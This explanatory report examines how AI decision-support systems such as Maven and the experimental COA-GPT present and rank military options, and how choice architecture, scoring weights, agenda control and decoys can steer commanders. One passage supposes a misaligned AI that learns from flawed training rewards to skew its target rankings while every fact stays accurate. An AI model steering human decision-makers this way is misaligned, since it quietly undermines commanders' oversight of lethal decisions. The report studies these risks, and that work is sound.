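# How AI systems that present options can shape military commanders' decisions

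## What does a commander see when an AI system presents options?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers assessments, options or recommendations to the person making a decision. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s, when they relied heavily on elaborate decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). With machine learning, developers now train much of the software on large volumes of data and write fewer of its rules by hand.

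The range of tasks has grown too. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues reviewed a largely American sample of products and proposals in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024) and sorted the tasks into awareness, planning and prediction. Planning includes selecting artillery targets, pairing them with weapons and generating courses of action. A course of action is one complete way of carrying out a mission, which a commander can accept, change or reject. Staff officers have long written them by hand. Prediction includes forecasts of how likely a course of action is to succeed. Probasco and colleagues are wary of these forecasts because few combat models that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated.

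The commander keeps the formal right to decide, but it is uncertain how much the preparation of the options has already settled by the time the commander chooses. Wood and colleagues count framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently, among the basic hazards of decision support.

### From a request to a short list

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an illustrative case in which intelligence analysts ask an AI system to find and prioritise targets in an area. The system combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. It then produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, the sources used and an estimate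 of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian buildings.

A targeting analyst picks one target and asks for ways to strike it. The system pairs available platforms with suitable munitions and optimises for low risk to civilians and friendly forces. When new intelligence arrives that the target is preparing to move, the analyst asks for fresh options that use only assets already on station. The system returns a revised course of action, a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and a new collateral damage estimate. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer can then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the greater danger to people nearby.

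The commander enters this sequence late, after the ranking has moved some targets down the list, the analyst has chosen one of the rest, and the restriction to assets on station has removed any alternative that would take longer to arrive. The option set is the courses of action presented to the commander, as distinct from all that were feasible. In the last step of the memo's case, it contains only one, so in practice the commander can either strike that way or risk losing the target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Their example supports this claim, although the analyst does much of the narrowing.

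The Maven Smart System, the US military's flagship software of this kind, works in much the same way. Built by the data company Palantir, it grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with AI that searched drone footage. The version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around them. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026).

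A user selects a detected target and sees the nearby strike assets, with the time to strike, distance and fuel requirements of each. An algorithm, named the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" according to Tom's Hardware, proposes and ranks these assets. The user orders the strike and watches its effects on the same interface. The top-ranked asset is a recommendation rather than a default that would take effect if nobody acted, because a person has to order the strike.

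Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, offer a second way to use these systems. In a demonstration that Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asks an assistant questions in ordinary language and receives proposed courses of action. Palantir was illustrating planned features, but CSIS finds the demonstration consistent with what a former chief technology officer for Maven has since described. Nearly all of this detail comes from demonstrations, company documents and interviews, so the screen in a working headquarters may look different.

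### Maven in the war with Iran, and since

On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran. The main official account of Maven's part comes from Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, he credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets". He put the number of users above 50,000 and described Maven as a single view for everyone from forward operators to the President.

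In June, Stanley added in a court filing, reported by C4ISRNET (2026), that xAI's language model Grok runs inside Maven and supports targeting among other missions. He linked it to strikes on 2,000 targets in the first four days but did not explain how operators had used it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, promised in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that he spoke of "advanced AI tools" without naming a system.

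Officials have confirmed that Maven supported targeting in Iran, and on what scale, but they have disclosed much less about the options it displayed there. Stanley told a Palantir conference in March that users could now go from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action" in one system. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, presents those remarks as an account of how US forces used Maven in the war. CSIS quotes the same presentation as a description of what the software can do. That reading is safer because, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran.

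Press reports go further, though they rely mostly on unnamed sources. Two sources told the Washington Post that Maven, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude, had generated hundreds of possible targets before the war, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises a Guardian report that described weapon recommendations that took account of stockpiles and past performance, and automated reasoning about the legal grounds for a strike.

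The most dramatic figure has the weakest support. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 "strike options" on the first day, but gives no source. US forces struck about 1,000 targets that day, so the figure may actually be a count of strikes. Even if Maven did produce that many options, they may have been single proposed attacks on about 1,000 different targets rather than alternatives for a commander to compare. The official totals for Iran count targets struck, not how many options a commander saw for each.

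Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the military uses these systems primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He said the systems do not assess whether more strikes bring victory. If he is right, the software gives commanders many options for attacking and few for waiting or holding back, and a commander who wants those has to think of them unaided. Feldstein was speaking as an outside analyst, though, so his account is not first-hand.

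Maven has meanwhile become a more permanent part of the US military. On 9 March Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own budget line. He expected the change to take effect by the end of September, according to the Reuters report in Aaj News' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* (2026). In a May statement, Stanley described the transition as still under way.

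By September, Maven supported logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). A licence agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves; about 5,500 Marines had used it in one month that summer (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In November the Coast Guard was also pursuing it (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

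Maven is one of several such systems. Israel has for years used Gospel and Lavender to generate target recommendations, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

### Who settles what the commander sees

People or software make at least six choices about how to present the raw data before it reaches the commander's screen. Public descriptions of Maven rarely identify who makes them, so the division of responsibility below is an inference from how the memo's case and the Maven demonstrations work. "Developer" means the company or government team that builds and configures the software, "operator" means the analyst who uses it, and "staff" means the officers who brief the commander.

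| Choice | What it covers | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Which targets, assets or courses of action appear at all | The developer sets detection thresholds and list length; the operator limits the request; the model generates the candidates; the staff drop some before the briefing |
| Order | Which entry comes first | The developer writes the scoring rule; the operator may choose how to sort; a language model picks the sequence when it writes the list itself |
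| Recommendation | Which option carries the mark of "best" | The developer decides whether the display has such a mark; the model assigns it; the staff endorse or replace it |
| Wording | For instance, lives saved or lives lost | The model, within the developer's instructions; the staff when they retell it |
| Numbers | Collateral damage, time to strike, chance of success | The developer chooses which figures to display; the model calculates them |
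| Labels | Confidence levels, coloured boxes | The developer sets the colours and cut-offs; the model supplies the score; the operator can correct a label |

The commander does not appear in the last column. A commander can send the staff back for more options or set the criteria in advance, and many do when an operation is unhurried. Doing so is harder when a target will move within minutes.

Developers' influence on what a commander sees is easy to overlook because it comes so early. An engineer may set the length of a list or the cut-off for "high confidence" months before anyone knows which decision it will affect. Language models also make it harder to find out why an option was left out. A conventional ranking follows a formula that someone can inspect, but a language model that drafts three courses of action in prose determines which options to include, their order and their wording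 in one pass, and its code doesn't show why it omitted a fourth.

### Choice architecture and steering

Behavioural economists call the way a choice is laid out its choice architecture. This covers which options appear, their order and wording, and which one is the default. Every display of options has a choice architecture, since a list has to start with something. Steering means shaping how a choice is presented to move the decision toward an outcome, while the human still formally decides.

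An invented example makes the mechanism concrete. A system has three ways to strike a missile launcher and ranks them by a score, where the lowest comes first:

score = minutes to strike + *w* × civilians at risk

The weight *w* expresses how many minutes of delay the system will trade for one fewer civilian at risk.

| Option | Minutes | Civilians at risk | Score, *w* = 1 | Score, *w* = 2 | Score, *w* = 6 |
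|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | **14** | 22 | 54 |
| B | 15 | 3 | 18 | **21** | 33 |
| C | 25 | 1 | 26 | 27 | **31** |

Each option comes first under one of the three weights. If the screen has room for only two options, a weight of 1 hides the one that endangers the fewest civilians, and a weight of 6 hides the fastest one. The times and casualty figures on the screen are accurate in all three cases. Whoever chose *w* has made a moral and tactical judgment that the commander may never learn of. Only experiments can show whether commanders would follow the ranking.

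Steering a commander differs from overriding one. A system overrides a commander's decision if it fires after being refused permission or blocks an attack the commander ordered. US officers tend to draw the line at overriding. A commander in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* separates AI that supports the kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it, from AI that controls it. The distinction is sound, but steering falls entirely on the "support" side, so a promise that humans make the final decision is compatible with any value of *w*.

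Steering also differs from giving false information. If the system in the example reported one civilian at risk from option A when the evidence pointed to eight, the figure would be wrong, and better intelligence could expose the error. The strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 170 people, seems to have involved an error of fact. Klare cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that US intelligence maps did not show the building's conversion to civilian use, and he says AI's role in the strike is unclear. A fact check could catch a mistake like that one, but it would find no error in any of the three rankings in the table.

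A hurried engineer or a staff officer with a favourite plan can steer a commander without bad intent. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims different from those its operators intended, could also steer the commander. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how such a system could arise without sabotage. Training could inadvertently reward it for targets that are easy to confirm, so that it learns to rank those above more valuable ones. The targets on its list could all be real and their coordinates correct, with only their order distorted.

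## How do military staffs present courses of action, and how have they shaped the choice?

Staff officers narrowed and ranked commanders' options long before software did. The US Army calls its method the military decision-making process and sets it out in field manual FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022). Software that drafts courses of action is mostly meant to speed up parts of this process, which already gives the people who prepare the options a good deal of influence over the result.

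### From an order to a recommendation

The process begins when an order arrives from a higher headquarters. In mission analysis, the staff work out which tasks the order states or implies, what forces and time they have, and how the enemy and terrain limit them. The commander then gives planning guidance. This is the commander's best chance to shape the options, because the staff won't spend time developing, for example, a river crossing that the commander has ruled out.

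Next the staff develop several courses of action and screen them. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists five tests, which the Army uses too:

- Feasible: the unit can do it with the time, space and resources available.
- Acceptable: the result is worth the cost.
- Suitable: it accomplishes the task and its purpose.
- Distinguishable: it differs from the other courses of action.
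- Complete: it covers all the tasks.

The staff then war-game the remaining courses of action. They play each one through as a series of moves, enemy responses and countermoves, and record losses, timings and the points at which the commander would have to make a decision. In Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a training module, a fictional commander names the evaluation criteria before the war game starts. The list includes tempo, risk, logistics, political considerations and likely friendly casualties. If the criteria were chosen after the war game, an officer could pick the ones on which a favourite plan did well.

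After the war game, the staff compare the courses of action and brief the commander, usually recommending one. At lower levels of command, this may be only a conversation with a few selected officers, according to Marine Corps University's *6-7 COA C&D Process*. The commander can change the recommended option, merge it with another, or, if time allows, reject every option and have the staff develop new ones.

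Headquarters that combine several services follow a similar sequence under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0). A revision of the manual added a requirement that combatant commands, the large regional or functional headquarters such as Central Command, give the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense multiple feasible options. It also directed planners to inform decision-makers of the operational and strategic risks.

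The test of distinguishability is meant to give the commander a real choice. Two versions of the same flank attack offer only one idea to consider. Options that really differ show the commander the trade-offs, such as giving up speed for safety. A rejected plan that differs from the chosen one can also become the contingency plan if the enemy does something unexpected.

### How weights settle a recommendation

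Staffs often compare options in a table called a decision matrix. They score each option on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add up the results for each option. In this invented example, a brigade has to take a town. It can advance quickly along the road or move more slowly under cover. Scores run from 1 to 3, and higher is better.

| Criterion | Road advance | Covered approach |
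|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 1 |
| Protection of own troops | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of supply | 2 | 2 |
| Total with weights 2, 1, 1 | **9** | 7 |
| Total with weights 1, 2, 1 | 7 | **9** |

As in the missile-launcher example, whoever sets the weights can determine the recommendation. The road advance leads by twice the difference between the weight on speed and the weight on protection. Supply makes no difference, because both options score 2 on it. With equal weights the options tie at 6, so weighting speed slightly more than protection, or the reverse, is enough to decide the recommendation.

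Someone who can't set the weights can get the same result by changing the list of criteria. Suppose the staff split speed into "time to reach the town" and "tempo", and the road advance still scores 3 on each while the covered approach scores 1 on each. With every criterion weighted equally, the totals are 9 and 7, the same as if speed had counted double. This is harder to spot than a weight of 2 because the table looks unweighted.

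Officers can also reverse a result by accident. Some matrices use ranks, where 1 is best and the lowest total wins. Suppose plan A ranks first on the more important of two criteria and second on the other, and plan B does the opposite. Doubling the more important criterion gives A 4 and B 5, so A correctly wins. But if an officer thinks of the top priority as "number one" and doubles the other criterion instead, A gets 5 and B gets 4, so B wins. In April 2016 the U.S. Army revised its own *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), which then held the planning chapters, partly to correct "errors in how to weight evaluation criteria".

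In the Army, the chief of staff or executive officer may assign weights to the evaluation criteria, guided by what the commander has said matters. Army manuals caution against treating the total weighted score as the decision. In *Tactical Decision Making*, an older thesis, Army major Davis reviewed US and selected foreign doctrine and found no agreement on how to select or use evaluation criteria.

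### Throwaway options

A throwaway option is a course of action that the staff include without expecting or wanting the commander to choose it. Some may result from laziness or manipulation, but others have more innocent causes. Officers may believe they already know what the commander wants and see little point in developing alternatives. They may also run out of time, according to *A Lesson from History* (2023), an article on From the Green Notebook, a website about military leadership.

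The five screening tests rule out few of these options. A slow frontal attack can be feasible, suitable, complete, different from the preferred plan and just about worth the losses, yet still be plainly worse than that plan. The tests also don't require the staff to put equal work into each option, or to find an officer who would defend each one.

The article's main example comes from Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War. In 415 BC the Athenian general Nicias wanted the assembly to call off an expedition to Sicily. When his arguments failed, he said the expedition would need an enormous force, hoping the cost would put people off. He had overlooked the risk that they would take his exaggerated option at face value, and the assembly voted him the force. The whole expedition was lost two years later.

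### Three choices put to American presidents

Three modern cases have become standard examples of officials shaping a leader's choice through the list of options. In each, the president, as commander-in-chief, chose from a list drawn up by senior officials rather than a brigade staff. The lists are fairly well known, but the officials' reasons for drawing them up as they did are much less certain.

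In November 1964, as South Vietnam's position worsened, President Lyndon Johnson had a working group under William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, study what to do. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war that leaked in 1971, describe the group's three options. Option A continued existing policy, with reprisals for attacks on Americans. Option B was rapid, sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Option C was slower, graduated military pressure with an openness to talks. Senior officials leaned toward C. On 1 December Johnson approved a limited first phase and accepted a later phase of graduated bombing only in principle. Sustained bombing of the North began the following March.

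The documents show that the list did not include withdrawal as a separate option. Many readers have inferred that the group wrote options A and B to make C look moderate. The layout fits that reading, but option B had support from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who were pressing for heavier and faster attacks of that kind. The omission of withdrawal is better evidence that the list shaped the choice. In October, George Ball, the under secretary of state, had written a long memorandum questioning the case for escalation. The president's advisers had it, but it did not reach Johnson until early 1965, so he was choosing among ways to carry on without having seen a serious argument against doing so.

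In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, offered President Barack Obama three levels of reinforcement: roughly 85,000 troops, 40,000 troops, or 10,000 troops who would mainly train Afghan forces. McChrystal favoured 40,000. Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), which draws on interviews and meeting notes, describes a meeting that November at which a frustrated Obama dismissed the largest option as unrealistic and told his advisers that they had really given him only one. Woodward also writes that General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, developed another option of about 20,000 troops, which others in the military leadership resisted presenting. Obama settled on 30,000, with a withdrawal to begin in July 2011.

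The troop numbers and Obama's final choice are on the public record, while his complaint rests on Woodward's reporting. The claim that commanders deliberately placed 40,000 between two unattractive numbers is an inference. In his memoir *Duty* (2014), Robert Gates, then defense secretary, rejected the idea of a military plot to box in the president. The same facts would also fit if McChrystal had worked out what his preferred strategy required, then added a larger and a smaller version because presidents expect alternatives. Either way, Obama found the list too narrow and demanded more work on it, which is how the right to reject is meant to be used. He could do so because the review lasted months and a senior officer was willing to develop a rival plan.

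**Soleimani, January 2020.** After a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq, military officials gave President Donald Trump a range of responses. These included killing Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general, according to *As Tensions With Iran Escalated, Trump Opted for Most Extreme Measure* (2020), a New York Times report by Helene Cooper, Eric Schmitt and colleagues. Trump first chose strikes on an Iranian-backed militia. Days later, after protesters had attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, he chose to kill Soleimani. The reporters write that this stunned top Pentagon officials. According to the report, officials had added the option mainly to make the others seem reasonable, and the Pentagon had often used improbable options this way since 2001.

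This is the only one of the three cases in which major reporting directly states a motive. The claim still rests on unnamed officials, some of whom may have wanted distance from a risky decision. NBC News reported later that month that Trump had authorised the killing seven months earlier, on the condition that Iranian aggression caused an American's death. If so, the officials were listing an option the president had already considered, and they had less reason to be surprised. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publicly defended the strike, saying that failing to act would have been negligent.

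The compromise effect is the tendency to favour a middle option once a more extreme one is added to the list. The first two cases roughly fit that pattern, but in the third the president took the extreme option, as the Athenians did. None of the cases can show how much the list influenced the decision, because nobody knows what these presidents would have chosen from a different list. They do show that a leader's formal right to decide is little help when advisers have left an option out, unless the leader thinks of it or someone from outside suggests it.

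### Do commanders compare options at all?

The psychologist Gary Klein has objected to the whole method since the 1980s. He and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions and found that they seldom compared alternatives. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of one workable response and imagined carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, the commander acted. Otherwise, the commander changed it or thought of another. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. On his account, an expert's first idea is usually good enough, and scoring it against two others wastes time that the enemy can use.

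When Klein tried out recognition-based planning methods with Army officers, they tended to say they already worked that way. Søren Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers for *What Military Commanders Do and How They Do It* (2022) and concluded that they made the key planning decisions by professional judgment, discretion and intuition. Both findings rely on officers' descriptions of their own thinking, which may be flattering, and neither shows that the resulting decisions were better.

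If Klein is right, commanders have often more or less decided before they see the matrix. This would limit how far a system could steer them through weights and scores, since a commander who already knows what to do has less use for the total. But it could make an early suggestion more powerful. A system that shows one plausible plan before the commander has formed a view supplies the first option, which would otherwise come from the commander's own recognition of the situation. The commander may then test that plan mentally and find it workable without ever thinking of another.

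The Army has made allowance for part of the objection. The planning handbook introduced on the U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process* page allows a commander to direct the staff to develop a single course of action, with branches for the most likely enemy response, but only when time is severely limited. It acknowledges that the choice will then often be intuitive. The argument for comparing options when there is more time is that intuition depends on experience of similar situations. Klein himself agreed with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), that people develop skilled intuition only where events follow regular patterns and they get enough practice with feedback to learn them. A fire commander may attend hundreds of house fires, but few generals have fought more than a handful of campaigns, and seldom against the same enemy.

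Unlike recognition, comparison also forces the officers responsible for supply, intelligence and artillery to look for problems that the commander might miss, and it gives subordinates a shared understanding of the reasons for the plan. Klein and the Army disagree less than they first seem to, because Klein's case is strongest for a familiar problem under time pressure, and the Army's for an unfamiliar one with days to plan.

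### When software drafts the options

COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army Research Laboratory, uses a language model to draft courses of action. The staff enter the mission, terrain and forces as text and images, along with extracts from military doctrine. The model proposes a course of action, revises it in response to human comments, and then tests it in a simulation built on the strategy game StarCraft II. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, favors careful adoption of such tools by armed forces. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, he notes that a human staff usually has time to evaluate two or three courses of action, while COA-GPT can produce dozens, each within seconds.

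That speed removes one innocent cause of throwaway options, because a staff with no time to develop a serious second plan could ask the software for ten. But the commander can still consider only two or three, so someone or something has to narrow the list. In a traditional headquarters, the officers who discard a plan can explain why, and an officer who disagrees can raise it with the commander. If software ranks dozens of plans and displays the top three, no officer sees most of the rejections. The software may also produce many small variations on one idea, which would fail the test of distinguishability however long the list is.

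Gallitelli warns mainly about the score used to rank the plans. The developers assessed COA-GPT's plans by friendly losses, enemy losses and a total reward. The reward adds 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or seizing key terrain, and subtracts 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. In an invented example, a frontal assault that destroys eight enemy units and loses five friendly ones earns 80 − 50 = 30 points. A manoeuvre that seizes two pieces of key terrain, cuts the enemy off and loses no units earns 20. Ranking by reward puts the assault first. A commander who also saw that the assault lost five units and the manoeuvre lost none might well reverse the order.

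Gallitelli points out that the scoring has no term for damage to civilians, the enemy's will to fight or the long-term political result. It also treats the simulated battlefield as fully visible and values all losses equally. He compares it with the body count in Vietnam, where Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's Pentagon measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units inflated their figures to please superiors, and the totals were a poor guide to whether the enemy would give up. Gallitelli cites a study by Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

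The comparison is fair as a warning, though COA-GPT is a laboratory experiment that used scores to test plans in a game. Developers of a fielded system could add terms for civilian harm or uncertainty, but they would have to decide how many points a civilian life is worth against a captured bridge. Staffs face the same problem when they choose weights for the decision matrix. Gallitelli would keep metrics, which he considers indispensable for working out what forces a task needs. He wants doctrine to treat AI as a tool for generating and testing courses of action, and to spell out the commander's responsibility to validate, question or reject what it produces.

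## Does it matter which options are shown?

Leaving an option off the list can change a commander's decision even when every figure about the remaining options is accurate.

In an invented example, a battalion is holding a town while its supplies run low, and it has five feasible courses of action. The middle column gives the value the commander would place on each after thinking it through, and the right-hand column gives the software's score. Higher is better in both.

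| Course of action | Commander's considered value | System's score |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 50 | 20 |
| Assault | 60 | **90** |
| Resupply | **70** | 30 |
| Ceasefire | 65 | 40 |
| Delay | 40 | 80 |

When the screen shows all five plans, the commander picks resupply. When it shows only withdrawal, assault and delay, the commander picks the assault, which also has the software's highest score. All three plans are feasible and accurately described, and the assault is the best of them by the commander's own values. If the staff then add a ceasefire plan that they worked out independently, the commander picks that instead, even though the staff still haven't found the best plan, resupply.

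If the system had shown the three plans it scored highest, which were assault, delay and ceasefire, the commander would have chosen the ceasefire. The commander chooses the assault only if the list leaves out both resupply and ceasefire, which the commander values more. Of the ten possible lists of three, six contain resupply, three contain ceasefire but not resupply, and one contains neither and so leads to the assault.

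Random gaps would therefore seldom have this effect, but gaps in real software need not be random. A system that has learned from a commander's past decisions might predict which plans the commander would prefer to the assault and leave them out. Software might also omit the two plans without anyone intending it. Resupply depends on stocks and transport, and a ceasefire depends on political authority. A planning tool trained on simulated combat may cover neither.

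The example assumes that the commander won't think of the missing plans. That is doubtful for resupply, which almost any officer short of ammunition would consider, but more plausible for an unusual plan. The commander in the example is rational and ranks the options consistently, but still chooses a plan worth 60 when one worth 70 was available, so training officers to resist cognitive biases would not fix the problem.

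### Agenda control

Political scientists use the term "agenda control" for the power to decide which options are put to a choice. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled it with an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget. The official makes one proposal, which voters can approve or reject but not amend. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fallback level that the official doesn't control. The official knows what the voters want, so he or she proposes the largest budget that at least half of them will accept over the fallback.

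An invented military version shows how much depends on the fallback. An air staff wants as many strikes as possible. The commander thinks 20 would be right and dislikes an excess exactly as much as a shortfall of the same size. The commander will therefore approve any number that is no further from 20 than the fallback is. For a fallback of *q* strikes, where *q* is below 20:

largest number approved = 20 + (20 − *q*) = 40 − *q*

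If rejection means no strikes at all, the staff can get 40, twice what the commander wants. If 10 strikes will go ahead regardless, they can get only 30. If the fallback is already 20 or more, they can't get any increase. A commander who lets the staff carry out 10 strikes without asking therefore ends up closer to 20 than one who insists on approving them all. Romer and Rosenthal reached the same conclusion about taxes. An official can threaten voters with having no service at all, and "the worse the status quo, the greater this threat". Most voters may be better off if the official can impose some tax without a vote, because the official can then no longer make that threat.

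In the last step of Rosen and Anderson-Samways's targeting case, the commander is shown a single strike option, and the target may escape if the commander rejects it. The worse the commander thinks an escape would be, the more danger to people nearby the commander will accept from that strike, even if a safer one was feasible.

Unlike these voters, a commander can tell the staff to come back with 20. Romer and Rosenthal's model rules that out. It also assumes a single vote and an official who knows everyone's preferences. Rosenthal conceded in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. It fits a commander best when there is too little time to ask for another proposal.

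Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the official make a series of proposals, each put to a vote against whatever the last vote had approved. The official then gets their favourite outcome whatever the starting point. This result depends on having several voters who disagree, because the official can assemble a different majority at each step. A single commander with settled preferences who works through a planning tool step by step accepts a step only if it improves on the last, and so can't finish worse off than at the start.

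Agenda control has also worked on real people. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) described how their large flying club chose a new fleet of aircraft. Members had strong opinions and had to choose among a few hundred possible fleets by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, so they broke the decision into a series of questions, each of which eliminated a group of fleets. The club chose the fleet they had aimed for. They then ran laboratory committees and found that the agenda could change which option won even when members' preferences stayed the same. They concluded that an agenda can control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but they did not know where that range ended.

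A series of questions can mislead one person too, even when every option is on the list at the start. Suppose a planning tool first asks the battalion commander whether to stay put (resupply or delay) or change the situation (assault, withdrawal or ceasefire). A commander who judges each group by its average value chooses change, because that group averages about 58 and staying put averages 55. The tool then asks whether to attack or disengage. The assault is worth 60, while withdrawal and ceasefire average 57.5, so the commander attacks. A commander who looked for the best plan in each group would have found resupply at the first question.

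### Decoys and compromises

Adding an option can also change which of the existing options people choose, even if nobody picks the new one. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated this in 1982 in experiments on product choice. Their decoy effect needs two options that each have an advantage, plus a third, the decoy, that is clearly worse than one of them but not clearly worse than the other. According to *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023), people then choose the option similar to the decoy more often and the other less often, and hardly ever choose the decoy.

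In an invented example, a northern route takes 4 hours with 10 expected casualties, and a southern route takes 8 hours with 4. The staff add a third route that takes 9 hours with 5. The southern route beats it on both counts, while the northern route beats it only on time. The two original routes have not changed, so a consistent commander would choose between them as before. If the decoy effect holds, more commanders will now choose the southern route.

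In 1989, Itamar Simonson demonstrated the compromise effect, the pull toward a middle option, in product choices. In a later experiment he ran with Amos Tversky, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When a third, much more expensive camera was added, 57% chose the mid-priced one and 22% the cheap one. Simonson also found that decoys tended to work better on people who expected to justify their choice to others. Commanders usually have to justify their choices, and "it beats that plan on both counts" is an easy reason to give.

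There is serious doubt about how far decoys work outside such experiments. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that the effect may be confined to products described entirely in numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. The effect typically failed to appear when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, or when a photograph conveyed even one attribute, such as the quality of a hotel room. Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that this was unsurprising, because a decoy does little when people care more about something else or don't notice that one option beats another. He added that well-designed studies often do find the effect, especially when price is an attribute.

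Both sides accept that decoys can work when people compare numbers, and military staffs often present plans that way. A decision matrix that scores each plan from 1 to 3 on each criterion is much like the toaster oven example, while live video of a vehicle in a village street is closer to the hotel photograph. If decoys affect commanders at all, they are more likely to do so in a planning table than on a video feed. The staff's own screening tests offer some protection, because they require courses of action to be distinguishable, and a poorer version of an existing plan should fail that test. An extreme plan that makes another look moderate would pass it, as many throwaway options do.

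### When doctors get a second alternative

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, mailed physicians and politicians scenarios from their own fields and randomly assigned each person a version with two options or three. In one scenario, 287 family doctors in Ontario considered a patient with hip pain from osteoarthritis. They could refer the patient to a surgeon, or make the referral and also start a new drug. Half of the doctors had one drug to consider, and half had two similar ones.

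Doctors were less likely to prescribe a new drug when they had two to choose from instead of one. According to the 1995 paper's abstract, 72% prescribed with one drug available and 53% with two, so referral without a new drug rose from 28% to 47%. Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* gives the same prescribing figures. A later trial by Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, reports the 1995 result differently, with 47% choosing a new drug when there was one and 28% when there were two, so referral alone rose from 53% to 72%. In both versions, prescribing fell by 19 percentage points.

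Redelmeier and Shafir thought that some doctors found it hard to decide between two similar drugs and avoided the decision by starting neither. They found a similar pattern among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding which patients should have surgery first. Members of the Ontario parliament were more likely to keep every hospital open when they had two candidates for closure instead of one, although only 41 members replied. The researchers described such effects as "often mild".

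Later studies have not confirmed the finding. Roswarski and Murray (2006), in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, gave 192 physicians in Indiana an osteoarthritis scenario. Almost the same share prescribed a new drug when they had one to consider (54.5%) as when they had two (56.0%). A second drug did seem to make doctors who didn't supervise medical students less likely to prescribe either, but that result comes from a small subgroup and could easily be due to chance.

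Altinger and colleagues found the reverse of the 1995 effect. They randomly assigned 402 American primary care doctors to see either one or several alternatives to the existing plan in two scenarios. The first scenario was an updated version of the hip case. In the second, a patient with back pain had asked for more of an opioid, and an alert suggested anti-inflammatory drugs instead.

| Scenario | Chose an alternative when offered one | Chose an alternative when offered two or more |
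|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both together | 44.0% | 62.1% |

If doctors picked at random, the share choosing an alternative would also rise, because alternatives would make up more of the list. It would go from 50% with one alternative to 67%, 75% and 80% with two, three and four. In the back pain scenario, the actual shares were 30.5%, 55.2%, 58.8% and 55.2%, so there was no overall rise after the second alternative.

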